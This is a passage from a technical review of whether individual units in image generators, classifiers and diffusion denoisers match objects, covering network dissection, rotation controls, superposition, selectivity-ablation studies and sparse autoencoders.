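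De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, reached a similar middle position for 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most similar unit of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small gap appeared in every pair of models, but an optimised rotation gave a higher correlation than either.

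Some evidence suggests that the axes defined by single units help performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small classifiers and rewarded each for either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network in one layer. The classifiers that matched the axes were more accurate for every layer tested. Part of this advantage may come from copying a network that had already learned the task, so a fairer comparison would reward some classifiers for matching a rotated copy of the reference.

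### The Progressive GAN

No one seems to have published a rotation test on an image generator, so the case for its axes rests on its design and on the results for classifiers. Karras and colleagues used leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.2 for negative values. It can be split into two parts:

$$\sigma(x) = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,|x|$$

The generator's activation function, a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.2, can be written as 0.6x + 0.4|x|. The first term treats all axes alike, and only the second favours the units. In ReLU, both weights are 0.5, so the generator's function is nearly as far from a straight line as ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of units at the join. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for leaky ReLUs with various slopes below 1, the slope at which the function becomes a straight line.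 This suggests that a slope of 0.2 is enough to make the units' axes special.

Pixelwise normalisation, the generator's other step between convolutions, does not favour single units over other directions. It divides the activations at each position by their root mean square, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. Yet Bau and colleagues found that adding this normalisation to a Progressive GAN increased the number of matched units by 19%. The increase cannot come from the normalisation favouring the units' axes. It may come from better pictures, or from the way a larger activation in one unit shrinks the others at the same position. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so it is not symmetric under rotation, but it lowered the number of matched concepts in AlexNet. Whether a normalisation is symmetric under rotation therefore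 doesn't predict how many units will match something.

De Varda and colleagues note that the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for every weight, may also encourage features to align with single units. Karras and colleagues trained with Adam.

By contrast, the axes of the generator's input should have no special meaning. The 512 random numbers come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, and no activation function acts on them before the first layer mixes them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) reports a consistent result in a smaller GAN that generates digits. A program started from the coordinate axes of the input and adjusted the directions until their effects were easy to tell apart. One direction began as an axis that changed which digit appeared and ended as a mixture of axes that changed only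 stroke thickness.

A rotation test on layer4 would be easy to run. An experimenter would multiply the 512 activations at each position by a random rotation, then dissect the rotated coordinates with the same pictures and masks used for the units. The segmentation network's errors would affect both counts of matches, and choosing the best match from many concepts would raise both equally. For a causal test, the experimenter could set the 20 rotated coordinates that best match trees to zero and see whether this removes as much tree as zeroing the 20 tree units did. If the inference above is right, it should remove less. If it removes at least as much, the tree units are convenient for studying the layer, but many other sets of directions would work as well.

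### Units with several uses

Even if the units' axes are special, a unit may have more than one use. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), a program that generated images to activate one unit of a classifier as strongly as possible kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other. Three features can share two units, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, reading along the three directions gives

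$$1, \quad -\tfrac{1}{2}, \quad -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

and a ReLU removes the two false readings because they are negative. When the first two are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

Scene generators would benefit from representing more kinds of detail than the 512 units in a layer, since a kitchen contains many more kinds than that and most are absent from any given position. A unit named "stove" may then help draw several other things. Dissection would not reveal this, because it keeps only the best-matching name for each unit. The living-room unit that people labeled "sofa" and dissection labeled "ceiling" may be an example.

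More systematic evidence comes from a GAN trained on many types of scene. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020), the generator receives a cluster number along with its random input, and training finds the clusters without labels. The researchers dissected one layer of 1,024 units separately for each of 20 clusters. The best-matching concept changed between clusters for 663 units (65%), compared with 562 (55%) in a similar generator trained with scene labels.

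These shares probably overstate how many units have different uses. A unit cannot match beds in a cluster without beds, and if two concepts score almost equally, a small difference between the pictures can change which name the unit gets. Still, a name that fits a unit in a generator trained on kitchens might not fit after training on a wider range of scenes.

If superposition is common, the best description of a layer lists more directions than the layer has units, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find such a list. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021) also looked for directions across units. It decomposed a generator's activations into patterns over units and positions, and found some that correspond to changes such as turning the subject to the side. Useful mixtures of units do not make the units' axes arbitrary, because a layer can have units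 that match objects far better than random directions do and also have features that no single unit captures.

### What unlabelled pictures can determine

There is a general argument that pictures alone cannot tell a network which factors produced them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose that at least two independent factors *z*₁, *z*₂, … determine each picture. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, although every component depends on every factor:

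$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{, almost everywhere}$$

Rotation is the simplest example. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are the rotated factors (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2. A model built on the rotated factors can produce the same pictures in the same proportions as one built on the originals, so no one could tell which set is the true one from any number of pictures.

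The theorem allows any function to turn factors into pictures, so it does not apply if the model or the data restrict that function. Later proofs identify restrictions that make recovery possible. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes each object by its own block of numbers. It assumes that each pixel depends on at most one block and that no object consists of parts that vary independently. A model that obeys the same pixel rule and reconstructs the pictures perfectly must then recover the objects' blocks, though it may reorder them and re-encode the numbers within each block. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for models that draw one image per block and add the images together.

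Neither proof covers the Progressive GAN, because a pixel in its pictures can depend on more than one object, as the reflections of inserted windows show. The proofs also concern blocks that each describe one particular object in one picture, while a tree unit responds to all the trees at once. They still show that a restricted architecture can make some internal descriptions available and rule out others. The Progressive GAN's convolutions and leaky ReLUs are restrictions of this sort, but nobody has proved that they lead to one unit per kind of object.

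### Untrained networks

In networks that process existing images, units match objects better after training than before, so the matches partly reflect learning. Training raised the accuracy of Le and colleagues' best face neuron by nearly 15 percentage points. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained on scenes, object and part units began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the photographs. They also dissected an AlexNet with random weights but do not discuss how it scored.

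There seems to be no published count of object-selective units in an untrained scene generator, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Unlike an untrained classifier, which can still be given real photographs, an untrained generator produces only meaningless images, so any matches between its units and objects would reflect the segmentation network's mistakes. Rotating a layer of the trained generator is a better control because it changes the axes without changing the images.

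## Comparing scene generators with classifiers, with other generators and with their training photographs

The kitchen generator has units for ovens and chairs although nobody labelled these objects in its training photographs. These units alone do not show how much difference labels make. Comparing the generator with a classifier trained on scene labels, and with other generators and networks trained without labels, gives a rough indication.

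### A scene classifier under the same test

In 2020 Bau and colleagues dissected the kitchen generator alongside VGG-16, a classifier trained on 1.8 million photographs, each labelled with one of 365 scene types. They used the same segmentation network, top-1% threshold and minimum IoU of 0.04 for both.

| | Kitchen generator, layer5 | Scene classifier, last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 512 | 512 |
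| Width of one position in the picture | 16 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Objects matched | 19 | 51 |
| Parts matched | 41 | 22 |
| Materials matched | 1 | 12 |
| Colours matched | 6 | 8 |

The classifier's labels are for scenes, not objects. Five of the 365 scene types, including "hangar" and "runway", involve aviation, but photographs of them do not always contain an aeroplane. Even so, one of the classifier's units matches aeroplanes.

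The table does not measure the effect of scene labels, because too much else differs. Bau and colleagues measured the classifier on photographs of all 365 scene types and the generator on the kitchens it generated, where no unit could match an aeroplane. This difference in images alone might explain why the classifier's units match more kinds of object. The two networks also have different architectures and opposite tasks. It would be fairer to run the classifier on the generated kitchens and count both networks' matches on the same pictures.

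The balance between units for objects and units for parts is harder to explain by the range of scenes. A classifier can use the presence of an oven without locating its edges exactly, whereas a generator has to draw each side in the right place, which may favour units for parts. The 1% threshold rule may also contribute, because it lowers the scores for large objects more than those for their halves.

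In the classifier, the number of matched objects is highest in the last convolutional layer, and the number of matched parts peaks two layers earlier. In the generator, both peak in the middle layers. The networks differ less than this suggests, because both have the most object units well away from the pixels, which are the classifier's input and the generator's output. The classifier has three more layers after the convolutional ones, but dissection cannot score their units because they have no maps.

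### Whether classifiers need selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether selective units matter to a classifier's performance. They studied networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They used mean selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on its preferred class with its average on all the others, a measure Gale and colleagues later criticised. They set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise in error was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.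 In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

Removing one unit from a finished network can be misleading if another unit does the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term for selectivity (SI), averaged over all units, to the quantity that training minimises:

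$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

A negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was no lower than normal even at a selectivity of 0.12. On CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested.

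A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective mixtures. These also became less selective under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. In those layers the penalty may have hidden the selectivity without removing it, and classifiers have most of their object units in late layers.

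*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that class selectivity helps a network learn during the first passes through its training data. Removing class-selective units from a finished network might then do little harm, even if they were important earlier in training.

### Measuring one class at a time

Bau, Zhou and their co-workers replied that average accuracy is the wrong measure of a specialised unit. In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed. But the more selective the unit, the more accuracy the network lost on the scene type most affected by the removal. They also tried to predict this scene type from the unit's overlap scores with visual concepts. A simple model fitted to three networks was right for 38.7% of the units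 in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 scene types.

In a 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on photographs they had not used for the ranking.

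| Units left on | Ski resort or not | All 365 scene types |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other scene types gave similar results. Removing the 20 units most important to a type reduced accuracy on that type to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by just 3.6 percentage points.

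Overall accuracy barely reflects how much worse the classifier became at recognizing ski resorts. Only 100 of the 36,500 test photographs are of ski resorts, so getting every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It actually fell by 0.7 points, so the 20 units also helped the classifier recognize other scenes.

However, Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect rather than their selectivity, so the experiment shows that recognising a scene type depends on a few units, but not that the units with the best matches are the important ones. A separate comparison gives some evidence that better-matched units matter more. Units that ranked among the four most important for many scene types had higher IoU scores than units that ranked there for one type or none.

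That comparison also suggests how both sides can be right. A unit that is active only on trees may help to recognise forests, parks and ski resorts. Its average activation is then high for many scene types, so its class selectivity is low. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and warned that their results might not apply to selectivity for features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), which later discussed the dispute, also treats what a unit responds to and what it contributes as separate questions.

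### What applies to generators

A generator doesn't classify anything, so neither overall accuracy nor accuracy on one class applies to it directly. The nearest equivalents are how realistic its pictures are and how much of one object it draws, respectively. Switching off 20 tree units removed about half of the tree area, but the pictures looked about as realistic as before. A church without trees is a plausible photograph, so these units would seem unimportant if judged only by realism, much as the damage to accuracy on ski resorts doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

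The warning not to infer importance from a match does apply to generators. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), which covers image reconstruction, some neurons were selective for speckle, a grainy noise, but restoring their activity did not improve the reconstructed images. For scene generators, a direct counterpart to the work of Morcos and colleagues would switch off each of a layer's 512 units in turn and compare how much of its matched object disappears with the unit's IoU. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, or to have trained a scene generator with a penalty on object selectivity, which would test whether it needs object-selective units.

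### Variants of the same generator

Changes to the training procedure affect how many units match objects. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compared layer4 in a baseline Progressive GAN and two modified versions. The first added minibatch statistics, which measure how much the images in the discriminator's current batch differ, so that it can give low scores to batches that are too uniform. This increased the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%. The second also had pixelwise normalisation, which raised the number of matched units by 19%.

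Adding minibatch statistics changes only the discriminator. The generator's architecture stays the same, so the extra variety must come from what the generator learned. One likely reason is that it had to draw more varied scenes to get high scores, and more varied scenes contain more kinds of object.

Bau and colleagues also dissected layer4 of a bedroom generator at several points during training. Later in training, more units matched objects, the matched objects were more varied, and the average IoU was higher. This fits the idea that the generator gradually learns what bedrooms contain.

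Part of the increase in both comparisons may come from the measurement. Because the segmentation network makes more mistakes on distorted pictures, a generator whose pictures improve could gain matches even if its units stayed equally selective. The problem is worst early in training, when a Progressive GAN produces only small, coarse images. Measuring only the checkpoints after the generator reached full resolution would reduce this problem. Bau and colleagues say that dissection is not meant for ranking GANs by quality.

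### Units shared with other networks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) does not use the segmentation network. It looks for units in a generator that behave like units in other networks, whatever those units represent. The generators were BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, both trained on ImageNet, and two StyleGAN2 networks, one trained on LSUN's cats and the other on its horses. The five other networks take images as input. One ResNet-50 learned from class labels and another, CLIP, from text paired with images. Two DINO networks and MAE, which fills in hidden parts of images, learned from images alone.

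To compare two networks, the researchers generated 1,600 images, recorded the generator's activation maps, and gave the images to the other network. They enlarged the maps to a common size and calculated the correlation for every pair of units. With *a*ⱼ(*i*, *p*) for the activation of the generator's unit *j* at position *p* of image *i*, and *b*ₖ(*i*, *p*) for unit *k* of the other network, it is

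$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,p}\,(a_j(i,p) - \bar a_j)(b_k(i,p) - \bar b_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}(a_j(i,p) - \bar a_j)^2 \;\sum_{i,p}(b_k(i,p) - \bar b_k)^2}}$$

The researchers kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best partners. A generator unit for dogs' ears might correlate best with a classifier unit for whole dogs, for example, but the pair fails if dozens of other generator units correlate better with that classifier unit. To find units shared by all six networks, they kept the generator units that had a partner in each of the other five and grouped those that duplicated one another.

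The networks typically shared about 50 concepts for each set of images. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, the person's head, hands and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone. The networks had different architectures and training tasks. Labels cannot explain all of this overlap, because DINO and MAE had no object labels and the StyleGAN2 networks had only photographs sorted into cats and horses.

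The rule for choosing pairs is weak because it sets no minimum correlation. If two networks of 1,000 units each had purely random correlations between them, each unit would have about an even chance of being its best partner's best match. About 500 pairs would therefore pass even if the rule allowed only one partner per unit, and it allows five, which lets more through. The number of pairs is poor evidence without a control, such as a rotated version of one network.

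Using the pairs to reconstruct photographs gives better evidence. The researchers searched for inputs that would make StyleGAN-XL reproduce 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When they also rewarded inputs that made the generator's units respond as their partners did to the photograph, a standard measure of pixel accuracy rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, which corresponds to roughly 28% less squared error. Pairs that matched only by chance would have been more likely to misdirect the search.

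Dravid and colleagues found further support in language models, where they looked for neurons that recur across networks in the same way. Switching off the 2,672 recurring neurons in a small model, about 7% of the neurons they considered, damaged its predictions much more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

Correlated units can also make the same mistake. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, a StyleGAN-XL unit and the matching unit in DINO were both active where the tongue would normally be. Both networks may have learned where tongues usually appear. The match is then evidence that the two units respond to the same pattern, but that pattern may be the tongue's usual surroundings rather than the tongue itself.

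The researchers adjusted the generator's input until the chosen units became less active, because switching units off directly caused artifacts in large generators trained on varied images. This could empty a glass of beer or remove food from a plate. The resulting pictures look more natural, but changing the input also changes other units, so these edits are weaker evidence of the chosen units' effects than the ablations of tree units are. None of the study's generators produced unlabelled scenes such as kitchens. ImageNet has a "church" class, but the church pictures came from a generator trained with class labels.

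### Shared dimensions without matching units

Networks can also organise objects in a similar way even if their single units do not correspond. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 vision networks. They showed each network 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similarly a layer close to the output responded to every pair. They then summarised each network's similarities as 50 dimensions, each with a weight of zero or more for every photograph. One dimension might have high weights for animals, and another for red things.

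A universality score measured how closely each dimension resembled its counterparts in the other networks, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same network gave a median of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across networks. People saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Eighty percent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by object or meaning. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, so the shared structure comes from learning.

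Labels explained little of the difference between networks, and architecture and the amount of training data had no significant effect. The training task mattered among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise had the least universal. But all 25 scored low compared with the rest of the collection, so these differences may not hold for networks trained on broader tasks.

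The study did not include image generators, and its dimensions are not units. Rotating a layer's responses doesn't change the similarities between them, so the method would find the same dimensions whether or not any single unit matched an object. The results support the view that different networks learn similar distinctions between objects, but not that each distinction has its own unit. A dimension's universality also had almost no correlation with how much it contributed to a network's similarities, so a widely shared dimension was not necessarily an important one here either.

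### Objects that generators leave out

A generator can learn units for many objects and still under-represent some of the objects in its training photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, segmented 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real photographs of the same type of scene and compared how much area each object covered. The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences, and the bedroom generator too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. Other under-represented objects included chairs and stove exhausts in kitchens, and coffee tables and ottomans in living rooms.

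Bau and colleagues summarised the differences in one number by applying the FID formula to the area covered by each kind of object instead of to image-recognition features. For bedrooms, the distance from the real photographs was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for the Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the later StyleGAN. Two random samples of the real photographs differed by 5.57. The newer generators are much closer to the right mixture of objects, but even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

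These counts cannot distinguish a missing person from one drawn so badly that the segmentation network does not recognise it. Bau and colleagues therefore took photographs that contained the missing objects and tried to make the Progressive GAN reproduce them. Searching for a suitable random input did not work well, so they searched for activations *r* at an intermediate layer from which the remaining layers *f* would produce something close to the photograph *x*:

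$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r}\, \ell(f(r),\, x)$$

Here *ℓ* measures the difference between two images. The function *f* can produce every picture that the whole generator can, each from some *r*. So if no *r* gives a picture with a fence, the whole generator cannot produce one either.

For the generator's own pictures, the method recovered the activations and the pixels almost perfectly. For real photographs, it often reproduced the scene but left out an object. Large human figures disappeared, and the building continued where they had stood. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator omits difficult objects entirely instead of drawing them badly.

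The conclusion is plausible but not certain for any one photograph. The search stayed close to activations that the early layers could produce, and it may not find the best *r* for a real photograph even though it succeeded on generated pictures. Still, the reconstructions agree with the object counts, which come from a separate test.

Rarity does not fully explain the omissions, because the generator omits people more than fountains even though people are more common in the church photographs. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open. People vary a great deal in pose and clothing and usually cover a small part of a church photograph, so training may penalize the generator less for leaving them out than for drawing them poorly.

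The kitchen results also show that a generator can have a unit for an object and still draw that object too rarely. The kitchen generator has units that match chairs and exhaust hoods, but its pictures under-represent both. If no unit matches an object, the object may be rare in the photographs, or the generator may draw it too rarely. Researchers have to compare the generated pictures with the photographs to find out which.

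## Evidence from diffusion models

Object-selective units could be peculiar to GANs. Diffusion models learn differently, by removing noise from images, so finding similar units in them would suggest a more general cause. Researchers have looked inside many diffusion models, but most of these learned from captioned images, so they are poor evidence about learning without labels.

A captioned model receives an encoding of the text along with the noisy picture. A network that has linked the word "oven" to the look of ovens can remove noise more accurately when the caption mentions one, so training favors learning the categories that people name. An uncaptioned, or unconditional, model receives only the noisy picture, so a channel that responds to ovens cannot come from the word "oven".

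### A denoiser trained on pictures alone

In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined the channels of a small model that they trained without captions or class labels. They used about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64×64 pixels. Human choices still shaped this collection, as they did LSUN's kitchens, because ImageNet's makers chose the photographs to illustrate named classes of object.

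The denoiser is a U-Net with about 13 million weights. Three encoder blocks shrink the image from 64×64 pixels to 8×8 while the number of channels grows from 64 to 256. A middle block with 512 channels follows, and each of its channels has an 8×8 map, like a unit in layer4 of the Progressive GAN. Three decoder blocks then restore the original size. Skip connections carry the output of each encoder block to the decoder block of the same size.

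For a photograph *x* with added noise *ε* of strength *σ*, the network's estimate *x̂* of the clean photograph should minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}(x + \sigma\varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

The best estimate is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Under heavy noise, a network that can distinguish a dog's face from a bird will get closer to this average than one that only smooths the picture. Recognising content therefore reduces the error, even though the error is computed only from pixel values.

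Kadkhodaie and colleagues reduced each channel's map to its average over all positions, which gives 512 numbers per picture in the middle block. They also averaged these numbers over many samples of noise. To find where the network separates picture from noise, they borrowed an idea from older denoisers, which convert a picture into a form where the content occupies a few large numbers and the noise spreads thinly over all of them. The small numbers can then go. If the U-Net works similarly, its activity should become concentrated in fewer channels wherever it removes noise. They measured this with the participation ratio. For *d* channels with averages *a*₁ to *a*_d, which are never negative, it is

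$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{d\,\sum_i a_i^2}$$

For a block with four channels whose averages are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 4² / (4 × 10), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all four were equally active and 0.25 if only one were active.

The ratio rose within the encoder blocks and fell in the middle and decoder blocks, as the idea predicts. In the middle block it was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, equivalent to 100 to 150 equally active channels out of 512. The pattern of activity there was also the most stable across noise levels, since more noise mainly strengthened the whole pattern. As the noise approached zero, the activity shrank, because a clean picture has no noise to remove. A channel that responds to dogs' faces under noise should therefore respond only weakly to a clean photograph of a dog, so "detector" is slightly misleading here too.

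### Selective and common channels

The same ratio can describe one channel across many pictures, with *d* replaced by the number of pictures. A channel that is equally active on 20 pictures out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest scores 0.02. Kadkhodaie and colleagues calculated this score for all 512 middle channels on about 50,000 photographs. The scores formed two groups, one of selective channels that responded to a small fraction of the photographs and one of common channels that responded to most of them.

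The photographs that most activated one selective channel showed dogs' faces. Those for other channels showed a bird on a branch, rectangular lattices, or a cylindrical object filling the frame. One photograph with people, repeating textures and left-right mirror symmetry strongly activated three selective channels, one for each of these features. The common channels, which were more active on average and less affected by the noise level, were harder to interpret. The researchers think they represent widely shared properties such as brightness and overall layout.

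The dog-face and bird channels resemble the object-selective units of the GANs, and they arose without captions, class labels or a discriminator. Other channels respond to lattices or mirror symmetry, which are not objects. Nobody has named and counted all the selective channels, so we can't tell from the published examples how many respond to objects.

The evidence for each name is also weaker than in dissection. A low ratio is evidence that a channel is rarely active, but not that the pictures activating it have anything in common. Only the top pictures suggest a common theme, and the butterfly units in AlexNet showed how unrepresentative those can be. A few extreme values can also produce a low ratio in a channel that is always active. For example, a channel with an activation of 100 on 10 pictures and 1 on the other 990 scores 0.04. Kadkhodaie and colleagues guard against weak background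 activity by setting a threshold for each channel based on its activity on noise-free pictures.

The study did not compare the channels' maps with the positions of objects, and it reports no precision or recall. The average over an 8×8 map cannot show whether a channel is active on a dog's face or on the grass beside it. A closer repeat of the GAN work would apply a segmentation network to images from a model trained on churches or kitchens without captions, and score each channel's map at several noise levels.

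Unlike the GAN studies, though, these results offer some evidence that single units are special. A random mixture of the 512 channels would include the common ones, which respond to most photographs and have the larger activations. Nearly every such mixture should therefore respond to most photographs, and the group of selective channels should disappear. The existence of that group suggests that this denoiser's activation basis differs from a random choice of axes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues did not test this by rotating the axes, so it remains an inference from the two groups of channels. It also concerns only how rarely a channel is active, and a rarely active channel could still respond to two unrelated things.

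The channels' function is also unknown. The June 2025 version of the study doesn't report switching off any single channel, whereas the GAN researchers switched off groups of tree and door units. Skip connections carry detailed information around the middle block, so a dog's face might still appear without the dog-face channel. Generation also runs the denoiser many times, so later steps could restore what an earlier ablation removed. An experiment could set the channel to zero at every step, start from the same noise as in an unaltered run, and check whether dogs lose their faces.

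### Pictures rebuilt from 512 averages

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested the channels as a group. They took the 512 averages for a target photograph and generated new pictures with the same averages. Their program starts from noise and alternates between adjusting the picture until its averages match the target's and using the denoiser to remove some of the noise.

A 64×64 colour picture has 12,288 values, 24 times as many as the representation, which means many different pictures can share the same averages. The eight new pictures made for each target resembled the target and one another. Large shapes stayed in place, while small details moved around. Some information about layout survives averaging over positions because the network pads the edges of its maps with zeros, which gives the filters a cue to where the border is. In an 8×8 map, most positions are close enough to the border for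 this to matter.

The averages also gave a meaningful measure of similarity. The nearest neighbours of a butterfly photograph showed other butterflies, and those of a tray of food showed many similar things side by side. For randomly chosen pairs of photographs, the researchers compared the distance between the two sets of averages with the distance between the collections of pictures that each set allows. The ratio of the two squared distances stayed within a factor of 2.9.

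When a standard clustering program grouped the photographs by their averages, the groups reflected what psychologists call the gist of a scene more than the identity of its objects. One group contained various round objects, another athletes or dogs on grass, and another sea creatures against blue water. The program grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced. It produced similar groups when started from the centres of ImageNet's classes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the patterns useful for removing noise are not object identities.

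That conclusion may go too far. Clustering uses the distance over all 512 numbers, and the common channels probably contribute most of that distance because they are more active. A channel for dogs' faces could be highly selective and still hardly affect which group a photograph is placed in. Repeating the clustering with only the selective channels would show whether objects matter more in those channels. ImageNet also has separate classes for over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network can represent "dog" without reproducing the classes. The groups overlapped less than the classes did partly because the program looks for well-separated groups.

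Rotating the 512 numbers would not change the results about reconstruction, similarity or clusters, so these results do not depend on individual channels. They show that the middle block contains a good deal of information about content. Only the split into selective and common channels concerns which channels hold that information.

### Readouts from many channels

Most studies of denoisers trained without captions have used readouts. A readout is a small program trained on labelled examples to predict, for example, a picture's class or the object at each pixel from the activations of a fixed network. Kadkhodaie and colleagues cite five earlier studies that used readouts with considerable success. In one of them, Baranchuk and colleagues (2021) used diffusion models, some of them trained on LSUN, to segment pictures with few labelled examples.

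A successful readout is weaker evidence than a selective unit because a readout can combine many faint signals, even in a layer with no selective units. Suppose that each of 512 channels is more active on ovens than on walls by a tenth of its standard deviation, and that the channels vary independently. With equal numbers of ovens and walls, a classifier using one channel would be right 52% of the time. Adding up all 512 channels would increase the separation by a factor of √512, to 2.26 standard deviations, and a classifier using the sum would be right 87% of the time.

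A readout that takes a weighted sum of the channels would work equally well if the layer were rotated, so its success is not evidence that single channels are special. The readout also depends on labels, because people adjusted its weights to find ovens.

*DDAE++* (2025) describes the information in diffusion models as distributed across layers, each contributing a different level of detail, which makes it hard to obtain one compact description of a picture. Diffusion models provide good features for tasks that label each pixel, but they often classify whole pictures less well than networks designed to learn representations without labels. The spread of information across layers is a reason to expect some objects to have no obvious unit in any one layer.

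Readouts can still help explain where the information comes from. In *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen et al. (2025) simplified a modern diffusion model step by step and checked the quality of its representation. Very few of the modern components mattered for that quality, and the final version resembled a classical denoising autoencoder, a much older kind of network that learns to repair damaged inputs. Denoising therefore seems to be enough to learn useful information about content, without most of the later additions.

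### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look for something between a single unit and a readout over the whole layer. Researchers use them to recover features that superposition would spread across a layer's units. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations *h* of another network. It turns them into a much longer list *f* of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

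$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total activity in the list:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty, with strength *λ*, favours explanations that use few features at a time. Each column of *W*_d is the direction that one feature adds to the layer. In steering, experimenters add more of that direction while the model generates a picture. Steering resembles inserting door units, except that it changes many channels along a learned direction.

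*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on diffusion models that had each learned, without captions, to generate one kind of picture (faces, dogs or LSUN churches). In the celebrity-face model, the SAE re-expressed 512 channels as 65,536 features. The researchers then used CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to learn how much each feature should contribute to a named change such as a smile. They ranked the features by these learned weights and tested how well the top ones could distinguish faces with an attribute from faces without it, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

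| Attribute | Best-ranked feature | Top 4 features | Top 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

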